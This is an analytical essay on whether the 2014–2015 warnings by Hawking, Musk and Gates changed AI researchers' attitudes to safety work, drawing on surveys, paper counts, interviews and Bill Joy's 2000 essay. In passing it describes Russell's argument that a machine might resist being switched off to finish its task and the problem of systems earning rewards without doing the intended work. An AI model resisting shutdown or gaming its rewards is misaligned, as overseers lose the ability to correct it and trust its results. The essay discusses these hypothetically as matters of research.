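In 2016 Grace and her colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". They defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than at making AI more capable. Their examples were making algorithms easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risk, formal verification, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. A respondent could therefore want more safety research without fearing superintelligence.

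Three later surveys included a similar question. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran the first in 2019 and reported it in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AI Impacts ran the second in 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the third in 2023 and reported it in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors* (2024).

| Survey | People invited | Replies | Definition of safety research | Wanted it prioritised more or much more |
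|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from NIPS and ICML | 352 (21%) | Original | 48% |
| 2019 | 3,030 authors from the same two conferences | 524 (17%) | Reworded | 68% |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | Original | 69% |
| 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | Original, with an added example for some respondents | 70% |

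(Later publications give the 2016 figure as 47 or 49 per cent.)

The rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be chance. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the table overstates how many answered this one. But even if only 100 had answered it each year, the margin of error for the difference would be about 13 points, and the rise was about 21. Nearly all of the rise came from people who would once have said "about the same" and now said "much more". The share who said "much more" grew from 14 to 33 per cent, while the share who said "more" was 35 per cent both times.

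Some of the rise had probably happened by 2019, but it is hard to say how much. Zhang and colleagues defined safety research as work to make AI more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what its operator intends, which few engineers would object to. They warned that this new definition might explain the jump from 2016. However, AI Impacts went back to the original definition in 2022 and got almost the same result, so the new wording probably made little difference. If so, most of the rise happened before ChatGPT.

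It is hard to credit Hawking, Musk and Gates with changing researchers' views, because the survey was done in 2016 and nobody knows what the figure was in 2013. Researchers who found the warnings persuasive had more than a year to change their minds before the survey, so the 48 per cent should already include any quick effect. If the 2013 figure was 20 per cent, many researchers had changed their minds, and the warnings, the open letter and Bostrom's book could all be causes, but there is very little change to explain if it was already 45 per cent.

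The warnings could have had a slow effect, because some young researchers might have read about them as students and only later published at these conferences. In 2016 the median respondent had worked in the field for six years, since around 2010. By 2023 the median respondent had started around 2018, with five years in their area of AI. The rise could therefore have come from newcomers, without any established researcher changing their mind. In 2022 AI Impacts sent the same questions again to people who had taken part in earlier surveys. Their answers should help to show whether changes after 2016 came from newcomers or from people changing their minds, but can't show what anyone thought before 2014.

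Fear of extinction doesn't explain the rise in support for safety research either. The average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 9 per cent in 2016, 14 per cent in 2022 and 9 per cent again in 2023. The 2023 respondents had more immediate reasons to want safety research. Of them, 86 per cent thought that false information spread by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

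Other questions were closer to what the celebrities had warned about. Respondents read a short argument by Stuart Russell, the textbook author, that a very capable system will pursue exactly the goal people give it, even when that goal leaves out something they care about. In 2016, 39 per cent said it described an important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 58 per cent in 2022 and 54 per cent in 2023. But in 2016 only about 8 per cent thought working on this problem was more valuable than working on others in AI, while 63 per cent thought it was less valuable. By 2022 those shares were 27 and 40 per cent.

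A year and a half after Hawking's BBC interview, most researchers at these conferences agreed that Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem. But hardly any thought their field should put it first, perhaps because they expected such machines to be decades away.

People close to the field ran these surveys. Bostrom's institute employed some of the 2016 team, and FLI and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work. Researchers who already cared about AI risk may also have been more likely to respond. Grace argues in *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods, that this bias is small because the invitations did not mention risk. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very intelligent machines gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar disaster, 5 per cent, as everyone else. That is a good check on the extinction figure,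 but it doesn't directly test whether the bias affected the share who wanted more safety research.

### Why other surveys seem to disagree

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He had polled 193 fellows of the AAAI, who are usually senior researchers, and 80 (41 per cent) had replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5 per cent considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

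Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2016 conference survey, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell, one of the best-known researchers worried about the risk, had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll. Bostrom also thought superintelligence might take longer than many experts expected. Dafoe and Russell were right, because a person can expect a danger in 40 years and still want others to start preparing now, especially if the preparation might take decades.

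The poll still gives some evidence of how urgent researchers considered the risk. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 2060 may agree with Hawking but see no reason to change subjects in 2016. This fits the low value that conference authors put on Russell's problem at the time.

A survey by University College London appears to contradict the conference surveys even more directly. Researchers there asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 sorted answers were about existential risk. Another 4.0 per cent were about keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 per cent, and hype about AI, at 5.1 per cent, also ranked above existential risk.

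Yet in the 2023 conference survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster in 50 years may still worry most about fraud this year. Similarly, many people call AI a threat when pollsters suggest it but rank other dangers higher. The UCL survey was larger, but Grace notes that only 4 per cent of the people invited replied, against 15 per cent for her own. She has an interest in defending her survey, but the difference in response rates is real.

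Karanam sees the UCL result as a correction to media hype about extinction. If the warnings were meant to make extinction the main worry of AI researchers, they had not succeeded a decade later. But existential risk is a small field, and even if only 3.4 per cent of the people who publish on AI chose to work on it, it would have many more researchers than in 2014.

Researchers now have better tools for following changes in opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees the group's views between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a standing panel that answers questions every month. In April and May 2026 its members again answered questions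 from the previous summer, and their expectations of AI's impact had risen within nine months. Surveying a similar panel in March 2014 and again in February 2015 would have answered much of the question about the warnings.

### Organisations and workshops

Founding dates of organisations, unlike the surveys, cover the years before 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed six years later, in 2011. CSER was founded in 2012, the Foundational Research Institute in 2013, FLI in 2014 and OpenAI in 2015. Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Leverhulme centre at Cambridge opened in 2016.

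About one new safety organisation was founded each year from 2011 to 2015, and two were founded in 2016. The pace had picked up before Hawking's article, and the warnings did not obviously change it. These numbers are tiny, though, and a volunteer group counts the same as a laboratory with wealthy backers. Several of the early institutes also studied other dangers, such as pandemics. A much clearer jump came later, with 24 new safety organisations in 2024 alone, many with five employees or fewer.

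Workshops are better evidence of whether mainstream researchers accepted the subject. In December 2012 Müller and Bostrom's group held a conference in Oxford on the risks of human-level AI, alongside a meeting of people trying to build it. In January 2015 the AAAI's annual conference included a workshop on AI and ethics, where MIRI presented a paper on designing AI systems that let people correct them. Papers were due the previous autumn, when the only warnings published were Hawking's article and Musk's tweet, so the later warnings had little or no influence on the workshop.

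AI safety moved from its own meetings into the main AI conferences around 2015 and 2016. In 2016 both ICML and NIPS held workshops on making machine learning reliable outside the laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Open Philanthropy had sent to Puerto Rico, helped organise them. NIPS held a workshop on "aligned" AI in 2017, and from 2019 two of the largest general AI conferences held safety workshops every year. People from the expert network of January 2015 did much of the organising.

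### Counting papers

Paper counts should be the most direct measure of what researchers did, but the available ones either start too late or depend heavily on how safety research is defined. In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published a bibliographic database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI. They tried to be comprehensive only for formal research from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a significant focus on safety, and found about 360 items, or roughly 72 a year. Their coverage of earlier years was patchy, so a rise from 2015 to 2016 might show only that they had searched 2016 more thoroughly.

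Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a much broader definition. It counted about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or 5,000 a year on average. The yearly number grew by 315 per cent over that period, but safety research still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research.

Machine learning was growing fast too, so the useful question is whether safety's share of AI research increased. Write S for the number of safety papers in a year and A for the number of all AI papers. The share changed by a factor of

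(S₂₀₂₂ / S₂₀₁₇) ÷ (A₂₀₂₂ / A₂₀₁₇).

Stanford University's *AI Index* puts AI publications at about 88,000 in 2010 and 240,000 in 2022, a 2.7-fold increase. More AI papers were published in 2017 than in 2010, so the increase from 2017 to 2022 must have been smaller. Safety papers grew by a factor of 4.15 over those five years, so their share of AI papers grew by a factor of at least 4.15 ÷ 2.7, or about 1.5.

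Judging by paper counts at NeurIPS, a conference where many safety researchers publish, safety research grew only slightly faster than machine learning as a whole. NeurIPS accepted 679 papers in 2017 and about 2,670 in 2022, 3.9 times as many. The growth in safety papers was only about 6 per cent more than would be expected from that increase. Much of it may reflect a larger number of researchers.

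None of these figures can show whether growth sped up in 2015, but there is good evidence that it did later. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for phrases specific to AI safety, with each paper counted once, find 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The number grew by 22 per cent in 2022 and then more than doubled in each of the next two years. Any increase in 2015 and 2016 involved far fewer papers than the growth that followed ChatGPT.

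### Publication lag and relabelling

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the June 2016 paper that later appeared in the White House report, set out five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from earning rewards without doing the intended task, supervising systems when human feedback is expensive, exploring safely, and handling situations unlike the training data. Dario Amodei, Steinhardt and their co-authors, most of them at Google or OpenAI, described these in the ordinary language of machine learning, so a graduate student could choose one and start work. The 2016 conference survey closed a week after the paper came out, so the 48 per cent effectively reflects support before the paper. The later rise in support for safety research is more consistent with influence from the paper than with direct influence from the warnings, although AlphaGo and many other advances came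 in the same years.

A rise in safety papers after June 2016 would be harder to interpret, because research takes time to fund, carry out and publish. Suppose a computer scientist read about Hawking's BBC interview in December 2014 and applied to FLI early the next year. She would learn in July 2015 that she had won a grant, and might receive the money that autumn. If she submitted a paper to NIPS the following spring, it would appear in December 2016, two years after the interview and six months after *Concrete Problems*.

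Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 new safety projects began in 2015 and each produced one paper, with 20 published in 2015, 50 in 2016 and 30 in 2017. The number of papers would peak in 2016. Someone looking only at publication dates might credit *Concrete Problems* for papers that researchers had begun before they could have read it. They could just as easily credit the warnings for papers from early 2015, some of which must have come from projects that started before any of the warnings.

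Relabelling is a different problem, and it affects paper counts even more than spending estimates. The number of papers labelled as safety research equals the number of relevant papers multiplied by the share whose authors use the label. If the number of relevant papers rises from 200 to 300 and the share using the label rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the count rises ninefold, from 10 to 90, while the amount of relevant work grows by only half.

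*Concrete Problems* gave researchers who had studied safe exploration and changes in data for years under other names a reason to use the AI safety label. In the 2019 survey, 15 per cent of respondents chose the highest level of familiarity with AI safety, which the questionnaire defined as having worked on the topic. That share is much larger than CSET's 2 per cent of papers, and most of these respondents were probably not working on superintelligence.

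Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system using people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research. Searches for it and closely related methods find 25 preprints from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. The number rose because companies adopted these methods to make commercial chatbots more useful, so counting all of those papers as safety research would greatly exaggerate the field's growth.

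But relabelling can also reflect a real change. A professor who would have avoided the words "AI safety" in 2013 but put them in a title in 2017 had become willing to associate with the subject in public. The warnings might have produced this change in respectability. However, Amodei and his co-authors made the label easier to accept partly by moving away from what Hawking and Musk had said. They wrote that researchers did not need to invoke extreme scenarios such as superintelligence to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

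## AI researchers' own accounts of what moved them

Some researchers have explained what changed their minds or their work, which counts of papers can't show. Hardly any cite a warning by Hawking, Musk or Gates as the main reason. In 2015 several leading figures in AI argued publicly against the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed that year's open letter, became alarmed only in 2023, and both said the reason was what new language models could do.

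### Objections from inside AI

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, was among the first to object. In November 2014, about two weeks after Musk's remarks at MIT, he published an essay arguing that AI was a tool and not a threat. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In his view, people had mistaken real progress on one narrow ability for progress towards a machine with a will of its own. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Brooks later dismissed Musk's call for regulation as nonsensical because nobody could foresee the danger the rules were meant to prevent (p. 100).

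Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the most quoted objection in March 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In his view, there might be a problem one day, but it was too far off for anyone to do useful work on it now. At a NIPS symposium that December, he compared the worry to planning for the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri, a nearby star system, according to *The AI Wars*, Conn's (2015) account of the event for FLI.

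Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, made a different argument at the same symposium. He said people harm each other because of basic instincts, which machines won't have unless someone builds them in. He could think of no reason to give a machine an instinct for self-preservation.

Stuart Russell thinks Ng's comparison would be fairer if people were already working on a plan to move the whole human race to Mars and had not considered what anyone would breathe there. Against LeCun, he argues that a machine could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has to stay on to complete the task.

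The disagreement with Ng is partly about when advanced AI will arrive, but mostly about whether safety research can achieve anything before people know what it will look like. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the symposium that early work could at least give researchers a framework to build on. He called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". Even Ng said he was glad others were studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to spend his own time on it.

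LeCun and Ng also thought that progress might stall and bring another AI winter, which helps to explain why they disliked the warnings. In a 2015 interview that Galanos quotes, LeCun complained about people who say that deep learning works just like the brain, because such claims raise the hopes of funders and investors, who then withdraw when the technology disappoints them (p. 102). To a researcher who remembers earlier collapses in funding, a warning that machines may soon outwit humanity is also hype, because it exaggerates their abilities much as an advertisement would.

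Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, objected for another reason. She had counted six Black people among an estimated 8,500 at the 2016 NIPS conference. Afterwards she wrote that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world (p. 95 of Galanos's thesis). She feared that a small, unrepresentative group was building technology that would benefit a few people and harm many.

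The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, worried that alarm would turn people against AI. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported on a panel discussion that ITIF held in mid-2015. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, accused some panellists of Luddism and said that apocalyptic talk could set back a technology that could relieve world hunger. The panel included Russell and MIRI's director, Nate Soares, who had said that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI.

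In January 2016 ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for opponents of technology, to the "alarmists" who had spread fear of an AI apocalypse. Atkinson criticised Musk and Hawking in particular, but conceded that neither was personally a Luddite. Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a definition of "Luddite" that included Alan Turing, Musk and Gates was odd. The award is weak evidence of what researchers thought, because ITIF is a policy organisation, but it shows that the warnings had made AI risk prominent enough to attract organised opposition.

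### Did the subject become easier to discuss?

According to Conn, few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015, "but that all changed quickly". Conn lists several developments from that year: the growing popularity of Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference, two open letters, countless articles quoting Musk, Hawking and Gates, Musk's gift, the new Cambridge centre and the launch of OpenAI. The last two came in December, too late to have changed many minds by the time of the symposium. FLI was behind several of the listed developments, so it had an interest in describing 2015 as a turning point.

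Conn's more careful claim is that many researchers still weren't worried at the end of the year, but most now agreed that it was better to consider safety sooner rather than later. Even this may not have been much of a change. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), published in May, summarised the blogger Scott Alexander's review of prominent researchers' opinions. Alexander found that sceptics and believers wanted nearly the same thing. Both wanted a few bright people to start on the preliminary problems while everyone else avoided panic and didn't try to ban AI research. He had deliberately looked for eminent researchers who took the risk seriously, so his list can't show how common their view was. But if the two sides already agreed in May, researchers may have held some of the views Conn saw in December for a while and only just begun to voice them.

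Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, wrote the summary because the media "relentlessly" focused on Musk, Hawking and Gates. She evidently thought readers who knew only the celebrities' opinions would want to hear from specialists before taking the subject seriously.

David Krueger was then a deep-learning student and is now a professor who works on AI safety. Looking back in 2026 on about twelve years of arguing with colleagues, he describes a smaller change than Conn does. He was excited when Russell began speaking out in 2013, but the deep-learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as representing an older kind of AI, and Russell's textbook impressed them less than it impressed outsiders.

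By 2016, Krueger recalls, researchers had mostly stopped mocking the subject. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs, as if he belonged to a cult. He attributes the new respect to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and to the first safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference. He also mentions that Musk had helped found OpenAI, which is separate from Musk's public warnings.

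Krueger's recollection is consistent with the 2016 survey, in which far more conference authors wanted extra safety research than ranked Russell's problem above other AI problems. Researchers had come to tolerate the subject without feeling that it concerned them.

Researchers could take money for safety work without sharing the fear behind it. Manuela Veloso won her FLI grant the same week she appeared on the ITIF panel, where she said she didn't think a machine combining all the human abilities, such as language and planning, was "within the future". She also regretted the idea of limiting innovation, saying that every technology, even a hair dryer, carries some danger.

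### Twenty-five interviews in Britain

Most researchers never publish their reasons for choosing a subject, which makes Galanos's interviews with 25 AI specialists between 2017 and 2020 useful. Nineteen of the 25 belonged to a robotics centre shared by two British universities, and their work ranged from computer vision to walking robots (p. 37). Galanos gave all 25 pseudonyms so that they could speak freely. The questions included how they felt about the concerns Musk and Hawking had expressed publicly (p. 200).

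In the chapters on hype and funding, interviewees describe changing their research plans because of money, and none describes doing so because of the warnings. A construction engineer said that reviewers would reject a proposal for traditional machine learning simply because it didn't promise AI (p. 129). An expert on virtual characters described a psychologist who wanted to use a small robot with autistic children. Colleagues told him not to promise speech recognition, because the technology didn't work on children's voices, but the reviewers wanted him to promise it anyway (p. 130). Another researcher admitted to taking money for one project and spending it on something else (p. 150).

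The main fear the interviewees expressed was of disappointing people. Several had lived through an AI winter or knew its history, and they thought exaggerated promises might bring another. The expert on virtual characters said that most of her colleagues hoped to do something "useful and incremental" and did not envision robots taking over the world. She would have been content with a robot that could help around the house, but didn't expect one soon (p. 129).

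Most interviewees attributed AI's rise in popularity to faster computers, larger collections of data and the success of deep learning. One described what he considered a turning point for public funding. He said a senior colleague had sat next to the British science minister, David Willetts, on a train to London while Willetts was preparing a paper on seven "great technologies", and had persuaded him to add robotics and AI as an eighth (p. 146). The story is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but Willetts did publish *Eight Great Technologies* in 2013, a year before Hawking's article. Some of the money British researchers were competing for in 2017 therefore came from a decision that the warnings can't have influenced.

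The warnings could have affected researchers indirectly, through funding. A researcher who used AI to study Parkinson's disease said that the funding councils' priorities respond to "all sorts of things", and he named the media first, ahead of government, society and academics with particular interests (p. 149). If press coverage of Hawking and Musk made officials more eager to fund AI, a scientist could have pursued that funding without knowing what had prompted it. But the money would have been for AI in general, with much of it going to make machines more capable.

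These interviews are better evidence about ordinary AI researchers than about the safety field. Galanos looked for specialists in AI and robotics, not people who had moved into safety, and nearly all the interviewees worked in British universities. Galanos invited another 25 people, but one declined and 24 never replied (p. 50). The thesis also omits much of the interview material, including what the interviewees thought about public outreach and science fiction, so someone may have said more about Hawking than it reports.

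### People who took up the subject

Several people who became important in AI safety were already concerned before the warnings. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. The first edition of Russell's textbook, published in the 1990s, had a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, and he raised the question at a major AI conference in 2013. Both men reached their view by thinking about where their field was heading.

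Publicity plays a larger part in accounts written in 2015 and 2016. In June 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published an essay on the short-term and long-term risks of AI. He began by noting that many people were now discussing the subject, citing Russell and other AI researchers, Musk and Gates, MIRI, Bostrom's bestselling book and the $10 million for research. He thought AI researchers should therefore set out their own views, and he offered his in the hope that others would follow. Steinhardt had already been to the Puerto Rico conference, so he didn't learn about AI risk from Musk, but the public discussion gave him a reason to write about it.

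Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz opened an October 2015 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, by noting that several "luminaries" had spoken about AI as a threat to humanity's future. They spent most of the article on nearer-term problems, such as software errors, cyberattacks and machines that follow instructions too literally. The warnings probably prompted the article, or at least its timing, but the two men used it to steer readers away from the threat the luminaries had described.

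Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, announced the paper on Google's research blog in June 2016. He wrote that the risks had received a lot of public attention, but most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. He and his co-authors wanted to connect that discussion to real machine-learning research. He, too, seems to have seen the publicity as something specialists needed to correct.

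### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton and Bengio did not change the direction of their work in 2014 and 2015, although both knew about the warnings, signed the open letter and had colleagues who raised the subject with them.

The New Yorker reported in November 2015 that Hinton had told Bostrom, at a meeting in London, that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He already expected bad consequences, but they seemed distant and he enjoyed his work.

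In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He had changed his mind for technical reasons. Large language models had far fewer connections than a human brain but knew much more than any one person, which suggested that they might have a better way of learning. Copies of a digital model can also study different data and share the resulting changes to their connections almost instantly, whereas people have to explain what they learn in words. Hinton had been trying to design computers that worked more like brains, and he came to think that the digital kind might be better.

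Bengio gave a similar reason. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that he and other scientists had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. ChatGPT's command of language had surprised him. Krueger remembers that Bengio had stopped treating the risk as nonsense years earlier and come to see it as a valid concern that a few people should think about, though not an urgent one.

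In an essay that August, Bengio also asked why he hadn't worried sooner. He suggested that researchers want to feel good about their work and protect themselves from thoughts that would make this difficult. If he is right, a warning from a physicist or a businessman was unlikely to have much effect on someone who had spent 30 years on neural networks.

Both men could sign the 2015 open letter without expecting a disaster, because it only asked for research. They did not become alarmed until 2023, so their signatures are not evidence that the 2014 warnings had alarmed them.

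| Researcher | What they did | Date of the account | Main cause they give | Do they mention the publicity or the celebrities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Ranked AI first among the century's risks | 2011 | His own expectations of AI | No; he spoke before the warnings |
| Stuart Russell | Began to speak publicly about losing control of AI in 2013 | 2013 onwards | An argument about what success in AI would mean | No, as a cause; he began before the warnings |
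| Jacob Steinhardt | Published his views on AI risk | 2015 | A public discussion that researchers ought to join | Yes; Musk and Gates, among others |
| Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz | Wrote about AI's risks for computer scientists | 2015 | Public concern, and nearer problems that needed attention | Yes; unnamed "luminaries" |
| Chris Olah | Helped to write *Concrete Problems* | 2016 | The need for practical research problems | Yes; public attention in general |
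| David Krueger | Worked on AI safety and argued for it | 2026 | The argument itself; encouragement from Russell | Yes, as publicity and not as his own reason |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google and warned about AI | 2023 | The performance of language models, and the advantages of digital learning | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | Turned to AI safety | 2023 | ChatGPT's abilities | No |

### How far to trust these accounts

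A scientist has good reason not to credit a celebrity. "I read Bostrom and found a gap in the argument" makes a better story than "I saw Elon Musk on the news", even if the news came first. Some people will leave out the celebrity deliberately, and others will honestly forget. It may be no accident that the accounts from 2015 and 2016 all mention the publicity, while Hinton's and Bengio's from 2023 don't. (Another explanation is that writers like to open with something in the news, and in 2015 the warnings were in the news.)

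A small number of interviews can also miss a real effect. Suppose that a share p of researchers changed their plans because of the warnings, and that a share r of those would admit it. If someone asks n randomly chosen researchers, the chance that none of them reports any influence is

(1 − pr)ⁿ.

If the warnings had influenced one researcher in ten, and half of those would admit it, there would still be about a 28 per cent chance (0.95²⁵) that none of Galanos's 25 interviewees would mention it. The interviewees were not a random sample, which makes their silence even harder to interpret. The safety field was so small in 2014 that even a rare effect would have mattered. If the warnings had drawn just 1 per cent of the 1,634 conference authors contacted for the 2016 survey into safety work, the field would have gained about 16 people.

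People also tend to name the last cause in a chain. Krueger credits *Concrete Problems* and a workshop with making the subject respectable. But Olah presented the paper as an answer to a speculative public discussion, and Steinhardt, who also worked on the paper and helped to organise the workshop, had written in 2015 that this discussion was a reason for researchers to speak up. Some of the credit Krueger gives the paper may therefore belong to the people who started the discussion, including Musk and Gates as well as Bostrom and Russell. Krueger could easily have missed this, because a student who finds that professors no longer laugh at a topic doesn't usually learn why.

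The people who could say the most about the warnings' effects may never have written about them. A researcher who considered safety work in 2015 but decided that it had become a subject for billionaires and tabloids would have carried on with computer vision and left no record of the decision. A teenager who read about Hawking, studied computer science and joined a safety team in 2022 would have little reason to publish a memoir. Published accounts can therefore leave out both harm and good that the warnings did, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

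### Did the warnings damage the subject's standing?

Some critics believe the publicity set AI safety back. They argue that the warnings tied a serious technical question to killer robots and to famous men with no training in AI, which made researchers feel accused and defensive. Some evidence supports this. Ng and Brooks responded with ridicule or impatience, and ITIF made the alarm the subject of a joke prize. Galanos has argued that researchers in symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming machines with explicit rules and logic, often criticised talk of existential risk because they remembered how earlier excitement had ended in lost funding. Krueger recalls growing complaints that superintelligence was a distraction, which he sees as the start of a lasting rift between people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics.

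The main reply is that the subject had little standing to lose. In 2013, before anyone famous had spoken about it, Karnofsky's friends in San Francisco found AI researchers reluctant to discuss it. Many researchers also dismissed Bostrom's book as mere philosophy, and presumably would have even without Musk's recommendation. The leaders of deep learning signed the open letter within weeks of Hawking's BBC interview, which they probably wouldn't have done if the warnings had caused serious damage. However, the subject's standing might have risen even faster without the warnings.

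A narrower complaint, that the warnings let sceptical researchers respond to the messenger and ignore the argument, is more convincing. In 2017 Brooks pointed out that Hawking and others who called AI an existential threat didn't work in AI. This gave his colleagues a reason to stop listening, but it didn't answer Russell, who did work in AI and had made a more careful case. Still, researchers might not have listened to Russell any more closely if Hawking had said nothing, since Krueger's colleagues in deep learning had a separate reason to dismiss Russell.

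## Bill Joy's 2000 essay as a comparison case

Sceptics about the effect of the 2014–2015 warnings can point to an April 2000 essay in *Wired*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote that new technologies might make humans extinct. The Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN covered the essay, but no field of AI safety research grew up around it. However, it probably helped bring public money to a different subject, the social effects of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules).

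### Joy's argument

Joy knew much more about computing than Hawking or Musk did. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, where he was chief scientist, and had written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system. Karin (2000), the director of a national computing partnership, noted in a response that July that Joy had also co-chaired the American president's advisory committee on information technology.

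In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that technology would advance faster and faster until people became robots or merged with them. Kurzweil also gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage arguing that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. Joy saw some merit in the reasoning, then turned the page and learned that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's.

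Joy's own argument is about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus, a molecular machine or an intelligent robot might keep copying itself. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would eventually require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe. Companies were developing all three for profit, which made it hard to separate dangerous work from useful work.

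The best-known of these dangers is "grey goo". In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny "assemblers" that could put molecules together to build almost anything, including more assemblers. He warned that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Joy had enjoyed the book in the 1980s. In 1999, a physicist told him that electronic components made from single molecules had become practical. Joy then reread the book, and this time the dangers dismayed him.

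The same news changed his mind about AI. Joy had expected computers to stop improving around 2010, when engineers would reach the physical limits of silicon. If molecular components removed that limit, progress could continue for another 30 years. Thirty years of doubling every 18 months is 20 doublings, and

2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000,

so by 2030 a computer might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Joy thought that this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that a robot species would be only a small step further. This is the weakest part of the essay, because he gave no account of how anyone would turn a fast computer into an intelligent one.

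Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. People could settle other planets, but they might take the danger with them. They could also build defences, such as Drexler's proposed "immune system" of protective machines, but these might attack the living things they were meant to protect. Joy instead proposed relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take, and inspectors would check companies as well as government laboratories. He admitted that this would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and would threaten privacy and trade secrets.

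Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, even though such weapons had no commercial value.

### Two replies

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about most of the dangers and often defended him against people who thought them impossible. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, rejected Joy's proposal to give up the dangerous technologies. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it came from countless separate projects to make things smaller. A country that gave it up would commit "economic suicide", he wrote, and the least responsible people would continue the work in secret. Governments would also have to tell cancer patients that they were stopping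 research that might cure them.

Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which engineers would give up specific designs but keep the rest of the field. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, proposed that nobody build a machine able to copy itself in the natural environment. Another idea was to store the copying instructions on a secure central computer, so that the machine would have to get them from there.

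Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people could manage self-replicating things. He estimated that the harm from viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. But programmers learned to stop viruses through thousands of small outbreaks, and people might not get a second chance to stop an engineered plague. Kurzweil replied that people would work much harder against a lethal threat, and they probably would, but only after they had noticed it.

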